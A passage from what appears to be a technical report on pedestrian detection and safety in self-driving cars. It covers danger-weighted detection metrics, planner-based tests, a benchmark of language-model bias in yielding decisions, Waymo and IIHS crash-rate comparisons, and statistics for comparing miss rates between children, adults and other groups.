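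Two other safeguards failed. Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car, and the operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that the woman's decision to cross there was unsafe. She died at the scene, and the operator was unhurt.

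Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber replayed the sensor data, the new version correctly labelled her 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the replay does not show how much each one helped.

A test that ignored labels would have counted her as detected throughout, while a benchmark with separate classes would have counted her as a missed pedestrian. That benchmark would also count someone standing safely on the pavement as missed if the detector mistook them for a signpost.

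### Weighting errors by danger

EPSM is a safety metric that separates dangerous misses from harmless ones. It needs the true position, speed and class of every object, so evaluators can use it on annotated recordings or simulations but not on a car in traffic. It scores object detection in three steps:

1. **Criticality**, from 0 to 1, is how necessary it is to detect the object. For a vehicle on a collision course, it is about 0.99 if the collision is one second away, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Near misses and vehicles behind also count. For a pedestrian, it is 1 if the car is within the distance the person could walk in 4 seconds, which is about 5 to 6 metres.
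2. **Severity**, also from 0 to 1, comes from the injury formulas above for people on foot or on bicycles, and from a separate model for vehicle occupants.
3. The weight of each miss, w, is its criticality, c, multiplied by its severity. The worst miss then counts 16 times, the next worst 4 times and the others once:

safety score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Suppose a street has nine vehicles with a criticality of 0 and a 40-year-old pedestrian with a criticality of 1, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The detector's recall is 90% whether it misses one of the vehicles or the pedestrian, but its safety score is 1 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

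Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 4,995 frames from simulated crashes. In one scene, the simulated detector missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The full metric also includes errors in detecting lanes. The sensors were simulated, so the results can't be used to rank real detectors.

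EPSM has a serious problem for comparisons by age because its injury formula gives younger people a lower risk, so a missed child lowers the safety score less than a missed adult. In the example above, missing an 8-year-old instead of the 40-year-old would raise the score from 0.36 to 0.50. Evaluators could avoid this by using the same age for everyone in the formula.

The metric also treats any risk of serious injury below 50% as harmless to a pedestrian, so the 45% risk from a half-second delay would fall in the same band as minor bodywork damage. The pedestrian circle is a weakness too, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 6 metres in less than half a second, so it is too late to stop by the time a pedestrian has full criticality. The circle shrinks for people who walk slowly and disappears for anyone standing still.

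#### A criticality measure for pedestrians

A later paper from the same group, *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem with the circle. Its method maps everywhere a pedestrian could reach within a set time, assuming a fast walk of 2.8 m/s and allowing for sudden turns, and everywhere the car could reach in the same time. If the two areas overlap, the pedestrian counts as critical. So does anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance, whether or not they are moving. For a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s², twice the braking distance is about 28 metres.

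The researchers compared their measure with older ones on simulated traffic. Precision here is the share of pedestrians marked critical who really were critical, and recall is the share of critical pedestrians that a measure marked.

| Measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 99% | 3% |
| Time to accident | 9% | 97% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 61% | 28% |
| New pedestrian measure | 96% | 45% |

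Time to collision does so badly because it is calculated as if everyone will keep moving as they are, so a pedestrian about to step off the kerb looks safe. The new measure is clearly better but still misses more than half of the critical pedestrians. The test probably favours it, because the researchers defined "critical" partly by a similar calculation of where people could walk.

They also trained a model to predict criticality for every kind of road user, and it reached an F1 score of 0.94. Its inputs include the number of laser points on an object and whether the object is visible to the camera. Both inputs indicate how easy the object is to detect, not how dangerous it would be to miss. A small child reflects few laser points, so such a model could learn to rate the people who are hardest to detect as the least important.

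### Testing with the planner

Evaluators can also measure whether an error changes what the car does. They run the planner once with the detector's output and once with the correct objects, then compare the two actions. With earlier planner-based metrics, they did this after a drive. Pham and colleagues use a similar idea while the car is moving, to decide which parts of an image need a closer look.

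Their main planner is a controller that calculates how hard the car must brake to stop before each object in its path, then carries on, slows down or brakes hard. For a stationary object and a car travelling at 50 km/h, it would slow down at up to 80 metres and brake hard within about 28. The method has four steps:

1. A detector searches a low-resolution image, and the planner chooses an action.
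2. The software places an imaginary object at each point on a grid of the road ahead and checks whether the planner's action would change.
3. The detector searches the areas where it would change again at higher resolution. It also rechecks the objects that led to the current action.
4. The planner chooses again, and the process repeats until there is nothing new to check.

The method chose the same action as a high-resolution search of the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while using about a quarter of the pixels.

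#### Missed pedestrians and cyclists

Those figures hide a wide gap between road users. Pham and colleagues counted the annotated objects that would require braking on their own, and how many of them the detector found. Their counts give these miss rates for searches of the whole image:

| Dataset | Vehicles, low resolution | Pedestrians and cyclists, low resolution | Vehicles, high resolution | Pedestrians and cyclists, high resolution |
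|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 18% | 87% | 11% | 54% |
| Argoverse 2 | 16% | 81% | 7% | 43% |
| Argoverse-HD | 31% | 69% | 6% | 55% |

At high resolution, the gap is between 36 and 49 percentage points. The high-resolution search also missed about half of the pedestrians the car had to brake for, so matching its actions does not make a car safe for pedestrians. The new method found 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists missed at low resolution, about as many as the full high-resolution search.

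These miss rates are for one small, general-purpose detector using a front camera. The samples of pedestrians and cyclists are small, at 100, 214 and 275. A person who appears in several frames is counted several times, so the number of individuals may be much smaller.

#### Finding more objects can make braking worse

Judging detectors by the car's actions can change which one looks best. Pham and colleagues also tested SAHI, which cuts each image into overlapping tiles and searches every tile. On average across the three datasets, the controller braked in 72% of the episodes that required it when using SAHI, compared with 67% when using an ordinary search at medium resolution. But only 41% of the episodes in which it braked with SAHI required braking, compared with 57% with the ordinary search. SAHI processed 13 times as many pixels but had a lower F1 score for braking, 51 compared with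 61.

A planner-based test can overlook dangerous errors if its planner ignores objects that matter. The controller considers only objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path, so a child at the kerb who is about to run out does not affect its action, and the test would count missing that child as harmless. A test using Uber's planner in Tempe could have hidden errors in a similar way, because that planner ignored unidentified objects unless they were directly in the SUV's path.

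### Who does the car stop for?

A vehicle that detects all pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally, as human drivers do. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* cites US research in which drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians, who waited about 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians. Longer waits can make people impatient and more likely to take risks.

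A conventional planner that receives only bounding boxes, classes and speeds has no direct information about skin tone or religion. But some researchers are building driving systems around general-purpose language models, which may have learned human prejudices from their training data. The paper's benchmark, FairYield, tests for such prejudices.

The researchers started with 3,346 street images in which a pedestrian near the car was about to cross. They had a model describe each scene in words, then removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and any text that implied the car had to stop. This left 3,157 scenarios. They made copies of each scenario that differed only in an added description of the pedestrian, such as "female", "elderly" or "wheelchair user", and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

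| Model | Typical stop rate | Differences between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 92% with no gender given, 61% for women, 10% for paralysed people |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for paralysed people, at least 99.6% for other disability descriptions |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men; lower for some ages and disabilities |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | About half a point between some religions |

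Because the scenarios were otherwise identical, the added words must have caused the differences. The presence of an extra sentence does not explain them by itself, since Qwen-3 stopped far more often for people described as "nondisabled" than for those described as "paralysed". The model may have ignored the crossing because a paralysed person about to walk across the road is implausible. Such an error would be as dangerous as one caused by prejudice.

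The test may exaggerate how strongly the models react. It records only the more probable answer, so a shift from 51% to 49% in favour of stopping counts as a complete change of decision.

#### Tests with images

The researchers could not find photographs that differed only in the pedestrian, so they used a weaker test for models that interpret images. They kept images for which the model's own output was that the pedestrian meant to cross and the car needed to stop. They then prompted the model separately to output whether the car should stop and what kind of person was in the image.

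Qwen-2.5-VL recommended stopping for 7% of the people it classified as having fair skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, recommending stopping for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. These classifications may be wrong, and the scenes also differed in other ways, such as lighting.

A more basic problem is that none of the models could safely drive a car for anyone, since their typical stop rates ranged from 1% to 30% in scenes they had already classified as requiring a stop.

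FairYield tested GPT-4o, an older model, and several small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All of them judged single scenes instead of driving. FairYield did not test any deployed driving system, so its results show that the way a pedestrian is described can affect a language model's decision to stop, but not that any car on the road behaves this way.

One remedy is to remove personal details before the model makes its decision. This would make a practical difference, because the model that described the scenes included gender 258 times unprompted. But removing every personal detail would also hide that a pedestrian is a child or is blind, and the car should leave those pedestrians more room. Developers would have to decide which details should be allowed to make the car more cautious, and check that none makes it less cautious.

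### Driving models that output no boxes

An end-to-end model, which turns sensor data into steering commands, may not output boxes around the road users it detects. Without them, testers cannot calculate its miss rate for children or cyclists. Some end-to-end models also output boxes, which help testers find faults but may not match the information the model uses to drive. The model could fail to slow down for a child it had boxed perfectly, or slow down for one it had not boxed.

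Testers can still compare groups by what the car does. They could show the model the same recorded street twice, once with an adult edited in and once with a child, and note when it begins to slow. The difference in when braking starts would be a better measure of danger than a miss rate. Testers could also use imaginary objects. Adding one to a planner's list is easy, but with an end-to-end model they would have to add a realistic person to every camera image, and to the lidar data if the model uses lidar.

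Such tests cannot easily separate a failure to detect someone from a decision not to stop for them. If the model brakes late for wheelchair users, its developers may not know whether to collect more images of wheelchairs or change how it learns to give way. Each comparison also needs a scene in which the person affects how the car drives. Annotators can add hundreds of children on pavements to a detection test, but children whom the car would never need to avoid are of no use in testing an end-to-end model.

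## What do crash records show for each kind of road user?

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists than human drivers would have over the same distance. In 271.3 million miles, they had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. Independent researchers also found a much lower crash rate overall, but they had too few crashes with people outside cars to confirm the figures for each group. No other operator publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. Crash records also can't show whether driverless cars protect children as well as adults, because there have been so few collisions and the published counts don't separate the two age groups.

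### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo publishes crash counts for its driverless miles on ordinary streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The newest release runs to the end of June 2026. In those miles, the cars had about 182 crashes that injured someone inside or outside the car. Human drivers would have had about 1,023, so the reduction is 82%. The counts include crashes that other people caused. These are the results for the main types of crash:

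| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Between vehicles, at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Between vehicles, side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
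| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's rounded counts using a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the figure for human drivers as exact.

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and the reduction is about as large for crashes with people outside cars as for crashes with other vehicles. The reduction is largest for pedestrians and smallest for motorcyclists, but their uncertainty intervals overlap and the difference could be due to chance. The much smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes is weak evidence about Waymo's perception, because in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind.

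Waymo's counts do not separate injuries to its own passengers from injuries to people in other vehicles. Airbags give a better idea of the risk to passengers. An airbag deployed in a Waymo car 0.05 times per million miles, 95% less often than the 1.06 times for human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, which is useful because driverless taxis often travel empty.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much these empty cars affect injury figures. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. When the driverless car had someone on board, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference. Fewer people can be hurt in a collision between vehicles when one is empty, but an empty car does not protect a pedestrian, so Waymo's results for pedestrians don't have this advantage.

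Waymo's crash reductions have changed little as its mileage has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which was peer-reviewed, covers the company's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarised the reductions in injury crashes as 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

Each update adds very few events. Between Waymo's March and June 2026 releases, the cars drove another 50.7 million miles. The count rose from six to seven for pedestrians and from six to eight for motorcyclists, and stayed at nine for cyclists. The two extra motorcycle crashes were enough to lower the reduction for motorcyclists from 84% to 82%.

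### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis operate, leaving out freeways. They then weight the crash rate in each small area by the number of miles Waymo drives there. Finally, they allow for an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police:

expected crashes = Σ (Waymo miles in area i × police-reported crash rate in area i) / (1 − 0.32)

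The benchmark depends heavily on the area chosen. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, more than three times the 1.95 for Phoenix.

The allowance for unreported crashes raises the benchmark by 47%. It is a national estimate, and the share of crashes that go unreported could be different for cyclists or in a particular city. But most of Waymo's advantage remains without the allowance, with reductions of about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

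The weighting does not account for the time of day, because the mileage records give only annual averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night. If Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

The benchmark also measures crashes per mile, but the risk to pedestrians depends on how often cars encounter them. A taxi that picks people up outside bars and stations may pass more pedestrians per mile than a commuter's car on the same streets. In that case, Waymo's advantage would be greater per encounter than per mile. It would be smaller per encounter if Waymo's routes avoid the most crowded streets.

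Another criticism, made by Streetsblog USA (2026), is that the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. In Waymo's comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

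None of these comparisons covers every kind of road. Analysts warn that the cars drive only on city streets the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

### An independent study

For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes that US operators had reported between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about a similar crash in an ordinary car. They kept 159 and discarded the rest as too minor. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles.

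Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities and years. But only five of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist:

| Road user | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

A ratio above 1 means that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo's estimated crash rate with cyclists was 19% higher, but the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times the human rate. With one fewer cyclist crash, Waymo's estimated rate would have been below the human rate. All three intervals include 1, so the study does not establish a difference for any of these groups.

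The two analyses disagree about cyclists largely because they use different human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark works out to 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' is 0.05, even though it also includes crashes without injuries. They did not adjust for unreported crashes and averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs where drivers may meet few cyclists.

Applying Teoh and colleagues' human rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles gives a much harsher test of the company's results:

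| Road user | Waymo injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, Teoh and colleagues' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 14 |

Waymo still has 69% fewer pedestrian crashes on this test, with an interval from 37% to 88% fewer. The reduction shrinks to 34% for cyclists, with an interval from 70% fewer crashes to 25% more. It is 42% for motorcyclists, with an interval from 75% fewer to 15% more.

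This test is probably too harsh, because it doesn't account for how much of Waymo's driving is in dense city centres, and Waymo's counts include minor injuries that the police might never hear about. But it does show that the advantage for pedestrians depends less on the benchmark than the advantage for cyclists and motorcyclists does.

### Other operators

Teoh and colleagues kept 159 crashes for analysis, including those with a human supervisor on board. Waymo had 89 of them. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Cruise had 50, Zoox had 10 and all other companies combined had 10. The researchers calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage data for the others.

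Cruise's 41 driverless crashes included two with pedestrians, one with a cyclist and one with a motorcyclist. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California mileage records to estimate Cruise's overall crash rate in San Francisco. But its "Multiple Vehicle Collision" category includes collisions with bicycles and scooters, so its categories cannot show how Cruise performed around cyclists.

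Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more serious front-to-rear crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle ran into them. Without Waymo, the ratio was about a seventh, with a much wider margin of error. The mix of crashes cannot show whether a company's cars hit pedestrians more or less often than human drivers do.

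Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a human driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Electrek. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.13 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance, so we could learn almost nothing about Tesla's safety around pedestrians even if its cars had no such crashes.

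The studies by Jang and by Teoh and colleagues used reports from US roads, so they do not cover driverless taxis in China. Chinese operators do not appear to have published crash rates by type of road user that could be compared with Waymo's.

### How can crash rates be low if detectors miss people?

Research detectors miss many more children than adults, yet Waymo's cars rarely injure pedestrians. One likely reason is that Waymo's system uses other sensors besides cameras and is trained on far more data than the research detectors.

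Speed also affects whether a late detection leads to a collision. Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits, and nearly half of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less. A car that brakes firmly after a half-second delay needs about 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 25 metres from 56 km/h (35 mph). If it detected a child 20 metres ahead, it would stop in time from 40 km/h and the late detection would go unnoticed, but from 56 km/h it would hit the child.

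Other people also prevent collisions. A pedestrian who sees that a car isn't slowing can step back, and a parent can hold on to a child. These near misses do not appear in crash records. Teoh and colleagues found that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in only three of 20 recorded collisions involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or users of small devices such as scooters.

Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers but don't compare the risk to children with the risk to adults. Human drivers may hit children more often than adults in similar situations, so Waymo's cars could be safer than human drivers for both groups and still put children at greater risk.

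### How many miles would reveal a gap for children?

If injuries happen at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is:

e^(−rN)

A rate high enough to make this chance only 5% is the upper limit that the data allow with 95% confidence. Solving for r gives:

r = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N

If Waymo's cars had injured no child pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles. With one injured child, that upper limit would rise to about 4.7 per 271.3 million miles, or one per 57 million.

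To judge whether that is good, we would need to know how often human drivers injure child pedestrians in the same places, but Waymo's release does not include this figure. The next table shows what would follow if children made up 10%, 5% or 2% of the pedestrian crashes in Waymo's human benchmark.

| Children's assumed share | Human rate | Miles needed with no child injured | Miles needed with one child injured |
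|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One per 29 million miles | 87 million | 138 million |
| 5% | One per 58 million miles | 175 million | 277 million |
| 2% | One per 146 million miles | 437 million | 692 million |

The last two columns give the distance Waymo would have to drive to establish, with 95% confidence, that it injures children less often than human drivers do. With one child injured, its present mileage would be enough if children's share were 10%, but slightly too low if it were 5%.

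Finding a difference between children and adults would take far longer. Suppose children would be a tenth of injured pedestrians if the cars protected everyone equally well, but each child's risk is actually double. Among seven injured pedestrians, we would expect 1.3 children instead of 0.7, which is too small a difference for any analysis to detect. An 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk would require about 125 pedestrian crashes, or about 4.8 billion miles at Waymo's current rate, which is 18 times what its cars have driven so far.

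Deaths are rarer still. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low to show a statistically significant difference.

### What crash records leave out

Waymo's release divides injury crashes by type, but neither it nor Teoh and colleagues' results include the injured person's age, skin tone or disability. A crash with a six-year-old or someone in a wheelchair is counted simply as a pedestrian crash. The comparison with human drivers leaves out users of e-scooters and similar devices because police data did not identify them.

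Federal reports give only the most serious injury in each crash, so they don't show how many people were hurt. Operators also write the crash descriptions and can withhold parts of them. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions contained deletions and that some were blank. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the same reports. Of 241 crashes with an injury, 18 had descriptions that didn't mention one.

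The wording can also affect how readers judge a crash. The damaged parts suggested that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the operator's descriptions. Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls, the comparison does not count that injury. Waymo excludes these cases because police records do not list untouched vehicles, so including them would make the comparison with human drivers unfair. The exclusion may matter more for cyclists, who can be badly hurt without being hit.

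Even complete injury records would not show the risk to each group without a count of how many people in that group the cars had passed. If two children were injured, the injury rate would be a hundred times higher if the cars had passed a million children than if they had passed a hundred million. That count can't be worked out from mileage records. Waymo could estimate it because its sensors continuously record the people around its cars, but the estimate would miss any children its software failed to detect.

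### Incidents involving children

In 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. According to Teoh and colleagues, the child had minor injuries. The car might have detected the child late, but it might also have predicted the child's path wrongly, or the child might have appeared too close for the car to stop even if it reacted promptly.

Investigators can tell these explanations apart if they have the car's logs, as they did after the Tempe collision. They can also find faults that no detection benchmark would reveal. For example, in 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person and probably worsened their injuries.

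A single collision can reveal a possible failure and help engineers fix it, but it isn't enough to tell how often that failure happens or whether children are at greater risk than adults. Collisions with children also attract more attention than most, so the cases in the news are a poor sample of all collisions.

US regulators are also investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Drivers must stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

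Waymo had already recalled its software over the problem and told NHTSA that it finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date. The inquiry has not yet reached a conclusion on whether the update was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

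Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Both this and NHTSA's account can be true, because the later incidents could have happened before March or gone without a citation. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

These incidents therefore add nothing to Waymo's injury figures, even though passing a stopped school bus endangers children. They also don't show that the cars failed to detect a child. The software might have missed the stop arm, or detected it and still directed the car to pass. Without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, we can't tell whether the cars pass them more often than human drivers do.

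## How should detection performance be compared between groups?

A sound comparison measures the share of people in each group that the detector misses at the confidence threshold the car would use. It reports these miss rates separately for near and distant people, hidden and visible people, and day and night, with margins of error because the groups of most concern are usually small. The gap between two groups is worth reporting, but closing it is a poor target by itself. A detector could close the gap between children and adults, for example, by missing more adults. Setting a maximum miss rate for every group avoids this problem.

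### A procedure in five steps

1. Choose the groups, by risk and by law, before looking at any results.
2. Label the people in the test images and measure how well the annotators agree.
3. Fix one confidence threshold for everyone, the one the vehicle would use.
4. Count misses for each group by distance, height in pixels, obstruction and light.
5. Compare the groups, with a margin of error on every figure.

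The groups that matter for road risk only partly overlap with those protected by discrimination law. Li and colleagues list race, sex, age, pregnancy, family status and disability among the characteristics that fairness research treats as protected. Camera images cannot reliably show several of these. A comparison based on risk would also include groups that discrimination law does not mention, such as cyclists and people in reflective clothing. Children and wheelchair users belong in both sets.

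Annotators' raw agreement can be misleading when a group is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of people on whom two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator marks 3% of pedestrians as children at random. They would still agree on 94.2% of pedestrians, so agreement of 97% gives a kappa of only 0.48.

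A few wrong labels can also hide part of a gap. If annotators had mistaken 1% of Li and colleagues' 19,524 adults for children, they would have added 195 adults to the 591 children, and the children's measured average miss rate would have fallen from 43.9% to about 38.9%.

The choice of threshold can change which detector looks fairer. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much more often detectors missed people seen side-on than people facing away. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for MGAN and for a YOLOv12 model with extra training on pedestrians:

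| Confidence threshold | MGAN | YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every box kept) | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.75 | 9.4 | 11.5 |

YOLOv12 has the smaller gap between groups at low thresholds and the larger one at high thresholds. For safety, only the result at the threshold closest to the one the car uses matters. That threshold applies to every pedestrian, because a detector that labels both adults and children "pedestrian" cannot use a lower one for children.

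A false alarm, such as a box drawn on a lamppost, contains neither a child nor an adult and so can't be assigned to a group. For this reason, Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared only misses. Testers should still publish one false-alarm rate for the whole test at the same threshold, because otherwise a developer could lower every group's miss rate by accepting more false alarms. They can report a danger-weighted score alongside these counts, but not in place of them.

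### Holding distance equal

Suppose a test route passes a school playing field, so most of the children in the images are far from the car. The numbers here are invented:

| Distance | Adults | Adults missed | Children | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 700 | 35 (5%) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Over 30 m | 300 | 90 (30%) | 70 | 28 (40%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **125 (12.5%)** | **100** | **31 (31%)** |

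The raw gap is 18.5 percentage points. But 70% of the children were over 30 metres away, compared with 30% of the adults. To hold distance equal, testers can work out what the adults' miss rate would be with the children's mix of distances:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

The adjusted gap is 31 − 22.5 = 8.5 points, so distance accounts for 10 of the original 18.5 points. Giving the children the adults' mix of distances instead produces a gap of 6.5 points. Both adjustments are legitimate, so testers need to state which mix they used.

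Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They reweight the whole test population to match a group's mix, then compare the group with the reweighted population. In the example, this gives a smaller gap of 7.1 points, because the population includes the children.

A simpler check is to drop the difficult cases and see whether the gap remains. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, the average gaps for posture and direction changed by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

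### When to report the raw gap, the adjusted gap or both

The raw gap describes whom the detector missed, and the adjusted gap helps explain why. If the children were far away only because of where the researchers recorded, the adjusted gap is a better estimate of the gap on other streets. But if the difference is one the group has everywhere, such as young children being short, adjusting for it removes part of the disadvantage the test was meant to measure.

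A performance gap can still harm people even when its cause is innocent. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe speech-recognition software that does worse for some speakers because their recordings are noisier. Those speakers still get worse transcripts, but the developers know to work on the noise.

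Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will often perform differently for different groups, because some groups contain more of the hard cases. They recommend publishing adjusted results alongside unadjusted ones, using knowledge of how the data were generated to choose the adjustment variables. They warn that adjustment can hide a badly trained model. Suppose a detector saw few small figures in training and so misses almost everyone who looks small. Adjusting for size could eliminate the gap between children and adults, even though more training images of small figures would have improved detection of children the most.

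Testers cannot always adjust for several differences between groups at once. For example, they can match children with adults by distance or by height in pixels, but hardly any adults match a small child on both.

Adjustment also cannot restore people whom the researchers left out, such as those below Li and colleagues' 50-pixel minimum.

In most cases, testers should publish the raw gap, the adjusted gap and the counts behind them. A table like the one above lets readers make their own adjustment. The raw gap alone is enough when the detector was tested on the groups under the same conditions, as in a staged test. The adjusted gap should never appear alone, because it can be zero while the detector misses far more children.

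### How precise is a miss rate?

At night, Faster RCNN missed 33.8% of the children in Li and colleagues' images, which fits 24 of 71. A standard way to calculate the margin of error for a small group is the Wilson interval, which has no connection with the 2019 skin-tone study:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.338, n = 71 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the children's miss rate at night is 24% to 45%. The adults' miss rate was 7.3%, far below that range, so the detector clearly missed children more often at night.

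It is harder to tell whether darkness widened the gap. The gap was 20.5 points by day and 26.5 at night, a rise of 6.0. The margin of error on that rise is about 12 points, nearly all of it from the small sample of 71 children, so the true change could be anything from a narrowing of 6 points to a widening of 18.

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for very small groups. If a detector finds all 20 wheelchair users in a test, it gives a miss rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval extends from 0% to 16%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups, reports a confidence interval for every score. For the area under the ROC curve, it switches methods for groups of 50 or fewer because the usual interval often fails to contain the true value in groups that small.

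#### How many people does a test need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d at the 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂) ] / d²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. Datasets usually have far more adults than children, and when adults are plentiful their term almost disappears. For a gap of 5 points:

| Miss rates | People in each group, if equal | Children needed if adults are plentiful |
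|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 280 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 590 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,560 | 780 |

The 591 children in Li and colleagues' study are therefore just enough to detect a 5-point gap in miss rate between children and adults, for a detector that misses about a fifth of adults. Wilson and colleagues' more cautious bound required thousands.

Detecting a change in the gap between children's and adults' miss rates takes many more children than detecting the gap itself. If children's miss rate rose from 25% by day to 30% at night while adults' stayed the same, a test would need about 1,250 children in daytime images and another 1,250 in night-time images to detect the change. That is nearly 18 times the number of children in the existing night-time images.

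### People in the same video are not independent cases

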